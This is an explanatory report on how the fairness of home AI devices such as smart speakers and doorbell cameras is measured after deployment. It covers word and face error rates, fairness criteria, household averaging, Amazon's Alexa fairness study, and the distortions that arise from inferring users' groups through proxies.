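# Monitoring and auditing the fairness of home AI systems after deployment

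## Home AI systems and how their fairness is measured

Home AI systems, such as smart speakers, doorbell cameras and household robots, are consumer products that use machine learning to interpret what people say, how they look or what they do in and around a home. Their manufacturers keep changing the software after the sale, so a speaker bought two years ago may have run several different speech models since then.

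The fairness of a home AI system depends on whether it works as well for some people as for others. A smart speaker may understand adults more often than children, or one dialect more often than another. A camera may identify some residents reliably but keep treating others as strangers. A *gap* is the difference between two groups in a measured rate, such as the share of commands that a device carries out correctly.

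Researchers have published little on measuring fairness gaps in home products. Much of the work on algorithmic fairness developed around credit and hiring decisions, where an institution records each decision and knows whom it concerned. At home, several people share one device, some of them have no account with the manufacturer, and nobody writes down what a person actually said to a smart speaker.

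### What the devices could do in late 2026

A smart speaker that sets a timer for fifty minutes instead of fifteen does little harm, but by late 2026 home assistants had taken on bigger tasks. Amazon had rebuilt its assistant Alexa around generative AI and sold the new version as Alexa+. *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* (Hively, 2026) reported that all members of Prime, Amazon's subscription programme, could use Alexa+ free on Echo devices, tablets, a phone app and the web. Its newer features included simpler set-up of household automations and a memory for details, according to *4 Cool New Alexa+ Features You Might Be Missing Out On* (Bonnett, 2026). On 28 October Amazon (2026) announced five more Alexa devices, including a bedside clock and a 16-inch display.

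Amazon launched Alexa+ in Japan the same day. *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site, describes the launch event, where an Amazon manager had the assistant put a rain jacket in a shopping cart and asked it to book a restaurant table for four. The manager also said that Alexa had carried out more than 2.6 billion smart-home actions for Japanese customers in a year. If one in a hundred of those had gone wrong, there would have been 26 million errors, and the average error rate would not show whose commands had failed.

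Apple's HomeView is a $299 smart display scheduled for sale from 13 November (Siddiqui, 2026, *Apple reveals its Nest Hub rival*). Apple advertises that it recognises up to six people and gives each a personalised screen. The new version of Apple's assistant, Siri AI, will be available only in English at first. *Here's how HomeView's facial recognition works* (Miller, 2026), citing the blogger John Gruber, explains that to be recognised, a person must have a registered personal device that supports Apple's AI features, is on the home Wi-Fi and was recently unlocked. A grandparent with an old phone or a child with none does not qualify. Apple says that people without such an iPhone or iPad still get general knowledge, natural conversation and better music discovery, but they cannot get answers that draw on their own messages and calendar. Because this difference comes from an eligibility rule,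 it would remain even if the recogniser never made an error, so anyone comparing groups of users needs to know the rule before attributing a difference to the model.

The second product is the doorbell camera. Doorbells from Amazon's Ring and Google's Nest can now try to name visitors. The owner labels a face once, and the camera checks for it in later visits. *Ring has been collecting visitor's facial biometrics without consent* (Hale, 2026) reports on a lawsuit over Ring's version, Familiar Faces, which can store the facial measurements of anyone who comes into view. Many of those people are *bystanders*, such as couriers, whom a home device records or assesses but who have no account with it. *Your Face on File* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a blog essay that draws on CNET's reporting, counts three proposed class actions against Amazon and Google and notes that both companies have switched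 the feature off in Illinois.

Home cameras have also begun to describe what they record. In June, MacRumors' *Apple to Add AI Video Descriptions and Smarter Notifications to Home App* (2026) reported that Apple would add written descriptions of video for owners of cameras that work with its software. The same month, Hall's *Google Home cameras will soon recognise you through your fashion sense* (2026) reported that Google planned to recognise people by their clothes. A description leaves more room for unequal treatment than a name, which is either right or wrong. For example, a notification might describe a courier bending to read a house number as making a delivery or as loitering at the door.

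Household robots were newer. Ring launched two in November, the Rover Cam and the Drone Cam, which patrol a house while its occupants are out, according to Henderson (2026), in *Ring quietly launches robots to secure your smart home*. So the people these robots meet are likely to be cleaners, carers or relatives with a key. Care functions also reach homes through voice assistants. At the Japanese launch, Amazon's regional manager for Alexa spoke of it helping older people with medical appointments and with checking that they had taken their medicine. An assistant that asks whether someone has taken a tablet and mishears "not yet" as "yes" makes the same kind of error as the speaker with its timer, but with far more at stake. Speech slurred by illness or age may make that error more likely.

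### The path of a voice command

A manufacturer can measure only what the system records, which depends on where each processing step runs. A request for a fifteen-minute timer illustrates the usual design of a cloud-based assistant.

The microphone stays on, and a small model on the device checks the incoming sound for the wake word, the name that opens a request. The device keeps a few seconds of sound in memory and overwrites them if the model doesn't detect the wake word. When the model misses a wake word that was spoken, the device doesn't process the request and usually keeps no record of it.

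When the model detects the wake word, the speaker sends the sound that follows to the manufacturer's servers. A speech recogniser turns the sound into text, in this case "set a timer for fifty minutes". A language model then identifies the request, using account information such as the names of the lamps, and selects an action. The servers send an instruction and a spoken reply to the speaker, which plays the reply and starts the timer. If the request concerns a light bulb or a restaurant, the servers also contact another company's service.

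The steps in the cloud can leave a detailed log of the time, the device and its software version, the recording, the transcript, the recogniser's confidence in that transcript, the chosen action and whether the action completed. The manufacturer's staff can read the log within company limits. The account holder can usually look up past requests in an app, but a guest who spoke the command cannot, and an outside researcher sees only what the device does in the room. The log normally has no *reference label*, the answer that counts as correct when someone scores a system's output. For the timer, the log holds a transcript with the word "fifty" and a record that the timer ran for fifty minutes, which looks like a success to the manufacturer.

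Apple keeps more of the processing inside the home. HomeView handles encrypted user data in an isolated part of its chip and draws personal answers from a search index on the user's iPhone, according to a Reuters article published by KSL, *Apple's HomeView brings personalized Siri to smart home* (2026). The display stores no private data. For cameras and microphones, Apple uses Secure Exclaves, compartments that run separately from the rest of the operating system. Apps, the rest of the system and Apple cannot access the data in them, according to MacRumors' *Apple Explains How HomeView Keeps Camera Data Private* (2026). However, Apple syncs the history of requests through the user's iCloud account, where the person who spoke can read a record of the conversation.

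This protection makes fairness harder to measure. If camera data never reaches Apple, Apple cannot use it to count how often HomeView fails to recognise older residents compared with younger ones. Apple could recruit volunteers, or have each device compute its own counts and send only the totals, but both take deliberate effort, and the totals are useful only if the device has data on which group each person belongs to. Ring may be moving in the same direction. *Ring is changing how it protects your security camera footage* (Wilmot, 2026) reported in August that a new encryption standard would become the default for Ring users worldwide. How much this limits Ring's own access to the footage depends on who holds the encryption keys.

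### Evaluation before release, monitoring and audit

A company can look for gaps at several points in a product's life. In pre-release evaluation, engineers might play recordings of several hundred people to the recogniser in a laboratory and compare the errors by age or accent. *Monitoring* is repeated or continuous measurement of a system while it is in use. The same company might check every week whether customers in one region repeat their commands more often than customers in another. An *audit* is a bounded examination of a system against a stated criterion, by the manufacturer or an outsider. An auditor might spend a month establishing whether the smart speaker's success rate for people over seventy is more than three percentage points below its rate for everyone else. Those three points are the *tolerance*, the largest acceptable gap.

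Pre-release evaluation covers only the model that was tested. iDrop News' *Apple Intelligence Wakes HomeKit Secure Video from Its Timeline Nightmare* reports that an early test version of Apple's new camera software seemed to recognise the reviewer's family members less well than the previous year's version had. The reviewer attributed this to an entirely new AI model. One person's impression of unfinished software is weak evidence about the finished product, but any new model can be better on average and worse for a particular family, and tests of the old model cannot reveal that.

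*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest official account of what makes monitoring difficult. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. The team held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 specialists from federal agencies, one with 26 experts from universities, industry and civil society, and one with 157 members of a NIST consortium. These figures add up to 216, although the document also gives a total of over 250. The team also reviewed literature, starting from 23 papers and following citations and suggestions until it had 87. Two reviewers then sorted the remarks and excerpts by theme.

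They arrived at six categories of monitoring:

| Category | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Functionality | whether the system continues to work as intended |
| Operational | whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure |
| Human factors | whether outputs are of high quality and transparent to people |
| Security | whether the system withstands attack and misuse |
| Compliance | whether it follows laws, standards and guidelines |
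| Large-scale impacts | whether its wider effects help people to flourish |

Fairness falls under several of the six monitoring categories rather than having its own. A smart speaker that fails more often for children has a functionality problem, finding out that those users are children is a matter of human factors, and any discrimination law that applies comes under compliance. A company that gave each category to a separate team could monitor all six without making anyone responsible for comparing groups of users.

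Several difficulties that Rao and colleagues collected bear directly on such a comparison. Participants complained that they lacked reliable reference labels, and one of the reviewed papers describes labels after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Participants also did not know how to tell when a model had become outdated. Some said they knew too little about who was using a system, and named use by children and in the care of older people among the uses that change the stakes. One participant asked how to tell whether adverse events disproportionately affect certain groups. The document lists that question under large-scale impacts but offers no method for answering it.

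Asking users directly may not help. A participant predicted that people would ignore automatic surveys, or that only the unhappy would reply. A paper in the review adds that people may not report a problem if reporting is burdensome or if they don't know they can. Both effects could distort comparisons between groups. For example, if older customers complain less often than younger ones about the same fault, complaint counts will make the product look better for older customers than it is. Logs are also hard to use, because the parts of a system often run in different places and keep separate records, as when a command passes from a speaker through a cloud service to another company's light bulb. Joining the records would help to find failures, but it would also reveal more about a household, and participants wanted to know how to review logs while preserving privacy.

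NIST did not record the workshops, so the quotations come from notes, and the literature review covered only papers released by June 2025. The document is mainly about advanced generative AI and does not focus on products for the home. It is good evidence of what practitioners find hard, but not of how common each difficulty is. Its definition of monitoring covers any type of measurement after deployment, "potentially 'continuous'", which would include a single audit, and its list of open questions includes a participant's "What is the difference between monitoring and an audit?" Another open question, which closely matches the doorbell case, is how small a change must be to need no monitoring when a company adds an AI feature to a product already on sale.

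### Error rates for speech and faces

Before comparing groups, an evaluator has to decide what counts as an error. The standard measure for speech is the *word error rate*. The evaluator lines up the system's transcript with a correct one and counts the words that the system substituted (S), deleted (D) or inserted (I). With N as the number of words in the correct transcript,

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

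The command "set a timer for fifteen minutes" has six words. If a smart speaker transcribes it as "set a timer for fifty minutes", one word is wrong and the word error rate is 1/6, or about 17%. If it transcribes another person's identical request as "set timer for fifteen minute", one word is missing and another is wrong, so the rate is 2/6, or about 33%. The second person still gets the right timer and the first does not, so comparing word error rates alone would misidentify which person the speaker serves badly. For a device that acts on spoken commands, the share of commands it carries out correctly is closer to what users care about, while the word error rate is more useful for locating the fault.

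Inserted words can push the word error rate above 100%, for instance when the recogniser adds speech from a television to a two-word command. A group's rate also depends on how the evaluator averages. Dividing the group's total errors by its total words gives talkative people more weight, while averaging each person's rate gives everyone the same weight. The two results can differ a good deal if one member of a household does most of the talking.

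Face recognition has two basic errors. A *false match* occurs when the system accepts images of two different people as the same person, as when a doorbell announces a courier under a neighbour's name. A *false non-match* occurs when it rejects two images of the same person, and the doorbell reports the owner's daughter as a stranger. Their rates have different denominators:

false match rate = false matches / comparisons between different people

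false non-match rate = false non-matches / comparisons of a person with themselves

The system gives each pair of images a similarity score and declares a match when the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches but more false non-matches. An evaluator who compares two groups on only one of these error rates may therefore miss a gap in the other.

The false match rate applies to a single comparison, but a doorbell compares each visitor with every face on its list. If the comparisons are independent, a stranger's chance of matching at least one face is 1 − (1 − f)^k, where f is the false match rate and k is the number of faces on the list. With f at 0.1%, the chance is about 0.6% for six faces and 4.9% for fifty. The same model would misname strangers about eight times as often at a house with fifty labelled faces as at one with six, so a gap between two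 neighbourhoods in how often strangers are misnamed could come from list length alone.

### Statistical parity and equal opportunity

Criteria of fairness compare such rates across groups. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a doctoral thesis at Graz University of Technology, names several that auditors commonly use. Write G for the group, Ŷ = 1 when the system gives a positive output, and Y = 1 when the case merits one. *Statistical parity* requires equal rates of a given output across groups:

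P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

*Equal opportunity* looks only at the cases that merit a positive output, and requires equal rates of a correct one among them:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

For the smart speaker, a positive output means that the device acts on a recording. Some recordings contain a real command, while others contain background speech that set off the wake-word detector by mistake, which the device should ignore. The example uses 1,000 recordings from each of two invented groups and assumes for simplicity that the device correctly handles every real command it acts on.

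| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Real commands | 800 | 800 |
| Real commands that the device acts on | 760 | 720 |
| Background recordings | 200 | 200 |
| Background recordings that the device acts on | 20 | 60 |
| Share of all recordings that the device acts on (statistical parity) | 78% | 78% |
| Share of real commands that the device acts on (equal opportunity) | 95% | 90% |

Statistical parity shows no gap, since the device acts on 780 recordings in each group. Equal opportunity shows a gap of five percentage points, because the device ignores 40 more real commands from Group B. The device also acts on 40 more of that group's background recordings, in which nobody is addressing it, so the totals match. *Equalized odds*, a stricter criterion that Ferrara also describes, requires equal rates of wrong positive outputs as well. It would reveal the difference in background recordings,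 where the device acts on 10% in Group A and 30% in Group B.

Statistical parity can also show a gap when equal opportunity shows none. Suppose the device acts on 95% of real commands and 10% of background speech for both groups, but only 600 of Group B's recordings are real commands because a television is often on. The device then acts on 610 of Group B's recordings, or 61%, against 78% for Group A, a statistical parity gap of 17 points. For a smart speaker, equal opportunity is usually the more sensible criterion, as few people want the device to act equally often whatever anyone has said. Statistical parity makes more sense when nobody can say which output is right, for example when a camera labels some visitors "suspicious".

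An auditor who measures fairness with a single figure still has to decide how large a gap to tolerate. Ferrara describes the common practice of comparing one number with a fixed threshold, and objects, among other things, that small groups can cross the threshold by chance alone. The thesis gives the four-fifths rule as an example, a rule of thumb from US employment practice that raises a warning when one group's success rate is less than 80% of another's. In the table, Group B's rate of 90% is about 95% of Group A's, so the speaker passes easily. The same results look worse as failure rates, because the device ignores one in ten of Group B's commands and one in twenty of Group A's. An audit criterion therefore has to state which rate it compares, and whether it uses the difference or the ratio.

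Equal opportunity takes more work to measure than statistical parity. A manufacturer can calculate statistical parity from its logs once it knows which group each recording belongs to, because the logs record when the device acted. To measure equal opportunity, somebody has to listen to the recordings and decide which of them were commands.

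## Working out which people and groups a device serves

Comparing groups requires knowing who gave each command, and home devices rarely record that. The manufacturer stores the name and address of the *account holder*, the person who set up the device. The *speaker* is whoever gives a command, and the *household* is everyone who lives with the device. When someone lives alone, all three are the same person. In a family home, the account holder may be a father who gives half of the commands, while his daughter and his mother are not named in the account.

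### How a household average hides a resident

The table shows two invented households, each with two adults and a six-year-old child. Both give 1,000 commands in a year.

| | Commands given | Carried out in Household 1 | Carried out in Household 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First adult | 500 | 450 (90%) | 475 (95%) |
| Second adult | 400 | 360 (90%) | 380 (95%) |
| Child | 100 | 90 (90%) | 45 (45%) |
| Whole household | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 900 (90%) |

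Both households score 90%, so a manufacturer that compares households finds no gap. In Household 2, the device fails on more than half of the child's commands, but she gives only a tenth of the total, and her parents' slightly better results offset her failures. The figures would be the same if an eighty-year-old grandfather took her place. Averaging the residents' individual success rates would reveal the difference (90% for Household 1 and 78% for Household 2), but this requires a record of who spoke. Sorting accounts by the holder's age doesn't help either, because both accounts belong to adults and the child's 55 failures count as adults' failures.

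Differences this large are plausible. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) cites recordings from head-mounted cameras in American homes, on which the word error rate was 30–37% for adults and 21–111% for children, with higher rates for younger children. The recordings were of ordinary conversations, not commands to a device. *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026) also found markedly more errors for children than for the adults talking with them. Among the children, errors rose with the severity of autism symptoms, which a comparison of children with adults would miss. Children under and over eight had similar error rates at the same severity.

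### What voice profiles add

Many smart speakers offer voice profiles. A resident enrols by speaking a few phrases, and a model converts each recording into a *speaker embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for similar voices. The system compares each later command with the enrolled voices and attributes it to the closest one. A manufacturer could use these attributions to calculate a success rate for each enrolled resident.

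*Graph-based Multi-View Fusion and Local Adaptation* (2022), by Chen, Meng and colleagues working on Alexa at Amazon, explains why telling voices apart is especially hard at home. The system has only a few labelled phrases per person, and relatives often sound alike. The embedding models also learn mostly from majority speakers, so they may be worse at recognising people with regional accents or in some age groups. The researchers simulated four-person households with recordings from VoxCeleb, a public collection of speech from YouTube videos. With two enrolment phrases per person, a standard method chose the wrong resident for 3.06% of recordings in randomly assembled households and 7.88% in households of similar voices. A method that also learned from 320 unlabelled recordings per household reduced these error rates to 0.92% and 2.41%.

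Another Amazon team, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2021), tested a household-specific method on the company's own real-world data in *Improving Speaker Identification for Shared Devices by Adapting Embeddings to Speaker Subsets*. The method cut the error by 49.2% in relative terms, which doesn't show how often the system still confused residents.

Even a small rate of misattributed commands can distort the results for someone who gives few commands. Suppose that in Household 2 the system attributes 8% of each person's commands to the wrong resident, with the errors split evenly between the other two. The child's profile then contains 92 of her own commands and 36 from her parents. The success rate calculated from her profile is about 59%, although her actual rate is 45%.

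Visitors also make it harder to work out whom a device serves, and Chen and colleagues' simulated households included none. In *Baselines and Protocols for Household Speaker Recognition*, Sholokhov, Liu and colleagues (2022) list unknown guests among the main challenges, along with short utterances and the need to learn voices without anyone enrolling. They also note that companies and researchers have published little about how to evaluate the many commercial products.

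A profile also identifies a resident without necessarily giving their age or dialect. Age can be estimated from the voice, but the estimates can be unreliable. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) played recordings of 278 children, all under 13, to general-purpose AI models and asked whether the speaker was over 13. Depending on the model and the recordings, 2.5% to 42.5% of the answers were wrong. Both extremes came from OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio Preview on the same set of children, with 2.5% errors on clips of about 30 seconds and 42.5% on clips of about 6 seconds, excluding the questions it refused to answer. The result for short clips is more relevant to smart speakers, because most commands to them are short.

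Some of the failures gave no warning. A software library encoded the audio twice, so one model received unreadable data, yet it returned confident estimates that averaged 36.8 years for children whose mean age was 7.4. OpenAI also replaced its model during the study, and the new one refused every question about whether a speaker was over 13. If a manufacturer sorted commands by estimated age, either kind of fault could suddenly remove children from its statistics. An update can break the path between microphone and model however good the model is, so the risk remains even though the models tested were no longer the newest when the paper appeared.

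### Amazon's 2022 study of Alexa

*Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition* (Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2022), a study by Amazon researchers, appears to be the fullest public account of group differences among actual users of a home assistant. It covers speech recognisers that Amazon tested on recordings from 2021, so it does not describe today's Alexa. The team grouped users by location and by voice to find those the recognisers served badly.

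For the search by location, the researchers used about 4.5 million hours of speech from 41,696 US ZIP codes, which they approximated from the devices' locations. They had no demographic information about individual speakers, so they used census data. If a census category made up at least 75% of a ZIP code's population, they assigned every speaker there to that category's group and treated the rest of the country as the comparison group. They compared groups by the recogniser's average confidence, which is its estimate of the probability that a transcript is correct, because confidence requires no reference labels. They considered several categories and chose one with a large difference in confidence. Its group covered 431 ZIP codes and 48,000 hours of speech, and had an average confidence 11.7% below the overall average. The researchers did not disclose the category.

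The team selected the category for its large gap, so the result does not show the gap in a typical category. Confidence is also an imperfect measure, since a recogniser can assign high confidence to "fifty" when someone said "fifteen". The researchers therefore measured word error rates on a smaller set of recordings that people had transcribed, with 2 hours of speech from the low-scoring ZIP codes and 31 hours from the others. The word error rate was 41.7% higher in the low-scoring ZIP codes. The paper gives only this relative difference, not the absolute rates. If the rate elsewhere had been 6%, for example, the rate in the low-scoring ZIP codes would have been 8.5%.

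The two groups asked for similar kinds of things, so different requests do not explain the gap between them. However, the researchers had removed the 3.9% of recordings with the lowest confidence because these were typically noise. Some may have been real commands from the people whose speech the recogniser handled least accurately.

To find a low-scoring group by voice, the researchers computed a speaker embedding from the part of each recording that contains the wake word and combined the embeddings for each speaker. A clustering algorithm then sorted the speakers into 50 clusters of similar voices. The researchers ranked the clusters by average confidence and treated the lowest 10% (five clusters) as the low-scoring group. This group's word error rate was 65.0% higher than everyone else's. It made up 10% of the population, while the low-scoring ZIP codes made up 0.8%.

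Dheram and colleagues concluded that voice clusters are better at finding gaps. The two gaps, 41.7% and 65.0%, come from different datasets, though, so comparing them gives only a rough guide. The researchers had also picked the clusters for low confidence, which makes a high error rate likely. They had not analysed who was in the five clusters, which might have contained mostly children, speakers of one dialect, people with a speech impairment, or a mixture. Amazon could improve the recogniser for such a group without knowing who belonged to it, but could not tell customers which people Alexa had worked poorly for.

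In the study, human transcribers also struggled with the same speech. Three people independently transcribed each recording, and no two versions matched for 26.2% of recordings from the low-scoring ZIP codes and 16.9% of the others. For the voice clusters, the figures were 16.7% and 11.8%. The researchers published a rate of disagreement between pairs of transcribers, 37.3% in the low-scoring ZIP codes and 27.6% elsewhere, but these numbers do not match their formula. When two transcribers agree and a third differs, the formula correctly counts two of the three pairs as disagreeing, but the published figures count only one. The correct rates are about 48.5% and 38.4%, which reduces the relative difference from 35% to 26%.

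Such disagreement makes the measured gap less reliable, because the word error rate is calculated by assuming that a human transcript is correct. If a transcriber mishears an unfamiliar accent, a correct output may be counted as an error. The transcriber may also make the same mistake as the recogniser, in which case the error is not counted. The transcripts are therefore least reliable for speakers with unfamiliar accents, who are the audit's main concern.

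Finally, the team tried two ways to reduce the gap between ZIP codes, using a different type of recogniser that started with a gap of 56.3%. The first added automatically transcribed speech from the low-scoring ZIP codes to the training data, which raised those ZIP codes' share of the data from 0.8% to 9.0%. The second gave the recogniser an extra input that marked which group of ZIP codes a recording came from.

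| Recogniser | Relative gap in word error rate | Errors in low-scoring ZIP codes | Errors elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3% | baseline | baseline |
| More training data from low-scoring ZIP codes | 46.2% | 5.0% fewer | 1.6% more |
| Group marker as extra input | 38.5% | 10.0% fewer | 1.6% more |
| Both methods | 40.0% | 9.0% fewer | 1.6% more |

Most of the improvement was real, but a small part came from worse results for the comparison group. With the extra training data, for example, the gap would have fallen only to about 48.5% if that group's error rate had stayed the same.

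The researchers had expected the two methods to work better together. To find out why this did not happen, they trained a classifier to predict a recording's group from its sound alone. It assigned only 40% of the recordings from the low-scoring ZIP codes to the low-scoring group. Many people in those ZIP codes evidently did not have the speech patterns that the recogniser handled poorly.

### What manufacturers have disclosed since

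No manufacturer appears to have published a successor to this study. In 2025 Amazon released a technical report on Nova Sonic, a speech model that already powered Alexa+, according to Digital Watch's *Amazon launches Nova Sonic AI for natural voice interactions*. The report gives word error rates on public benchmarks, including one with questions in Indian, British, Australian and other regional varieties of English. Such a benchmark can show whether a model handles an accent in prepared recordings, but not how often it fails for customers with that accent.

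OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a pre-release test of the company's voice assistant, using spoken questions generated in 27 English voices from a wide range of countries. OpenAI found performance "marginally but not significantly worse" than with its standard voices. With so few voices, a test can easily miss a problem that affects one accent or age group.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with what companies had disclosed about the risks. One of its cases is a 2020 Stanford finding that speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft had an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. *Whose Risks Count?* rates this risk as one the companies disclosed neither before nor after the finding. Amazon's 2022 paper hardly counts as disclosure, because it does not name the census category.

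Tests by outsiders suggest that such gaps remain. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) tested recognisers from Apple, Amazon, Google and IBM on speech from the Pacific Northwest, and found average word error rates of 20% for African American speakers and 15% for Caucasian American speakers. Amazon's recogniser had the lowest rates, 9% and 7%. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) found that two newer closed models that answer spoken questions directly were each about five percentage points less accurate for Mandarin-accented voices than for General American ones.

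### How a proxy distorts a gap

The ZIP codes in the Alexa study are a *proxy*, an observable feature used in place of group membership that wasn't recorded. Sorting people by a proxy puts some of them in the wrong group, which usually makes the groups look more alike than they are.

The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Let a and b be the true success rates of Group A and Group B. Of the people whom the proxy places in Group A, a share p really belong there and the remaining 1 − p belong to Group B. Of those it places in Group B, a share q really belong there. Provided that outcomes do not depend on the proxy within a true group, the observed rates are

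observed rate for A = p × a + (1 − p) × b

observed rate for B = (1 − q) × a + q × b

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

observed gap = (p + q − 1) × (a − b)

Suppose the speaker carries out 85% of Group A's commands and 95% of Group B's, with p = 0.8 and q = 0.95. The observed rates are 87% and 94.5%, so a true gap of 10 percentage points appears as 7.5. A true gap of 4 points would appear as 3 and just pass an audit with a 3-point tolerance. An auditor who knows p and q can recover the true gap by dividing the observed gap by p + q − 1. If p and q add up to 1, the proxy carries no information and the observed gap is zero whatever the true gap is.

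In the formula, p is the share of people in a proxy group who really belong to it. This is easy to confuse with another measure of a proxy's accuracy, the share of the true group that the proxy finds. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, inferred the race of 1.85 million North Carolina voters from their names and addresses, and compared the results with the race the voters had stated when they registered. Of the voters classified as Black, 73.9% had described themselves as Black. But the method found only 64.7% of all self-described Black voters, and classified most of those it missed as white.

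The value of p also depends on which group the auditor means. Under the 75% census rule, at least three quarters of residents in the low-scoring ZIP codes had the chosen census attribute, although Alexa's users there may have differed. But only 40% of the recordings had the acoustic traits that Amazon's classifier associated with the low-scoring group. If p was 0.4 for people whose speech has those traits, and q was close to 1, the true gap for them would be about two and a half times the observed one. This is only an illustration, because the classifier used a strict cut-off and nobody checked its results against the speakers' own descriptions.

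### When errors in the proxy are related to the outcome

The formula assumes that outcomes do not depend on the proxy within a true group. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (2022) lists several studies that make this assumption, but it is doubtful in homes. A ZIP code can predict internet quality or street noise, and both affect how well a smart speaker works, regardless of who is talking.

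In an invented example, an area has 1,000 people, 800 of them in Group A, and the surrounding region has 10,000, 9,500 of them in Group B. As before, p = 0.8 and q = 0.95. The recogniser works equally well for both groups, but poor connections in the area reduce the success rate there to 85%, against 95% in the region. The proxy shows a gap of 10 points. The true gap is only 5.9 points, because 500 members of Group A live in the region and have good connections. Dividing by 0.75 to correct for the proxy gives 13.3 points, which is even further from the true figure.

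*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives more extreme examples from lending. In one, a high-income neighbourhood has 70 applicants from one racial group and 30 from another, and a low-income neighbourhood has the reverse. The bank approves everyone in the high-income neighbourhood and nobody in the low-income one. The two groups' true approval rates are 70% and 30%, a gap of 40 points, but an auditor who infers race from neighbourhood would measure a gap of 100 points. The formula would have predicted a gap of 16 points. In a second example, the bank favours the disadvantaged group within each neighbourhood, and a true gap of 10 points appears as 46.

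Both effects appear in real data. Xin and colleagues matched the North Carolina voters with average car insurance premiums for their ZIP code, age and gender. Based on self-reported race, Black drivers faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than white drivers. Misclassification alone would have shrunk this difference to $1.71, but the proxy produced a difference of $3.42 because it misclassified people more often in racially homogeneous ZIP codes and premiums also varied by ZIP code. A proxy that relies on addresses is particularly risky when the outcome also depends on location.

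Errors in estimating age from the voice can exaggerate or hide a gap in how well a device works for children and adults. If a model mistakes some children for adults, these may be the children with the clearest, most adult-sounding speech. The group it labels as children would then be left with the voices that are hardest to understand, which would exaggerate the gap. If the model instead mistook noisy, indistinct recordings of children for adults, it would move the worst failures into the adult group and understate the gap. Nobody can tell which has happened from the estimated ages alone.

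Some auditors try to avoid misclassification by counting each person as a partial member of several groups. Someone with a 70% probability of belonging to Group A counts as 0.7 of a member of Group A and 0.3 of a member of Group B. Chen and colleagues compared this weighting with ordinary classification by neighbourhood on about 17 million US mortgage applications that recorded the applicants' race. Classification exaggerated the racial gaps and weighting understated them. The results also depended on the probability required to classify someone. Raising it from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63%.

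Weighting is accurate if people with the same proxy value have the same outcomes on average, whatever their group. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues, 2024) points out that weighting is necessarily biased if outcomes still differ by group among otherwise similar people, which is the kind of unfairness an audit is meant to detect. Hard classification, which replaces probabilities with single labels, can also lose a lot of information. In a test on income data, *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) found that hard classification removed more than half of the signal for one combination of racial differences and about a tenth for another.

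Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, showed that proxy information alone generally cannot determine the gap between groups, and proposed calculating the range of values that the data allow. That range can be wide. Suppose everyone in the invented area and region gives one command, and the speaker carries out 87% of commands in the area and 94.5% in the region. At one extreme, all the failures in the area and as many as possible in the region fall on Group A, and its success rate is 48 points below Group B's. At the other extreme, all the failures fall on Group B, and Group A's rate is 7 points higher. An auditor who wants a narrower range has to use outside knowledge, for example that the two groups' rates in the same area cannot differ by more than 20 points.

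### Four sources of group information

A manufacturer can ask people about themselves, infer their group from names and addresses, cluster their voices, or collect only privacy-protected totals, but none of these options is best in every respect.

| Method | Accuracy | Coverage in a home | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | High if people answer honestly | Only those who answer, often just the account holder | High if the company stores each answer |
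| Name and address | Moderate for race in the US, and no use for disability or age | Nearly all account holders, but not other speakers | High, as the company infers a sensitive trait without asking |
| Voice clusters | Good for finding badly recognised voices, unknown for named groups | Anyone who speaks, including guests | High, as it uses voice measurements of everyone |
| Privacy-protected totals | As good as the underlying answers, minus added noise | Only devices and people that take part | Lowest, though not zero |

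Self-report is the simplest method in principle, but few people may answer. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024) reports that only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members had stated their race or ethnicity. LinkedIn, where the researchers worked, considered correcting statistically for who had chosen to answer, but decided that the results would not be reliable enough to act on. In a household, if one resident answers for everyone, the company obtains data about people who never agreed to provide it, which the law in many places restricts. If each resident must answer individually, young children and people with dementia will often be missing.

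For name-and-address inference, auditors commonly use *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding*. It starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to each racial or ethnic group, according to the census, and then adjusts those shares for location. For surname s, location g and group r,

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / the sum of the same product over all groups

Suppose 30% of people with a device owner's surname belong to Group R, and the owner's ZIP code is home to 0.2% of all members of Group R and 0.05% of everyone else. Multiplying the surname and ZIP code figures gives 0.3 × 0.002 = 0.0006 for Group R and 0.7 × 0.0005 = 0.00035 for everyone else. The probability that the owner belongs to Group R therefore rises from 30% to 0.0006 / (0.0006 + 0.00035), or about 63%.

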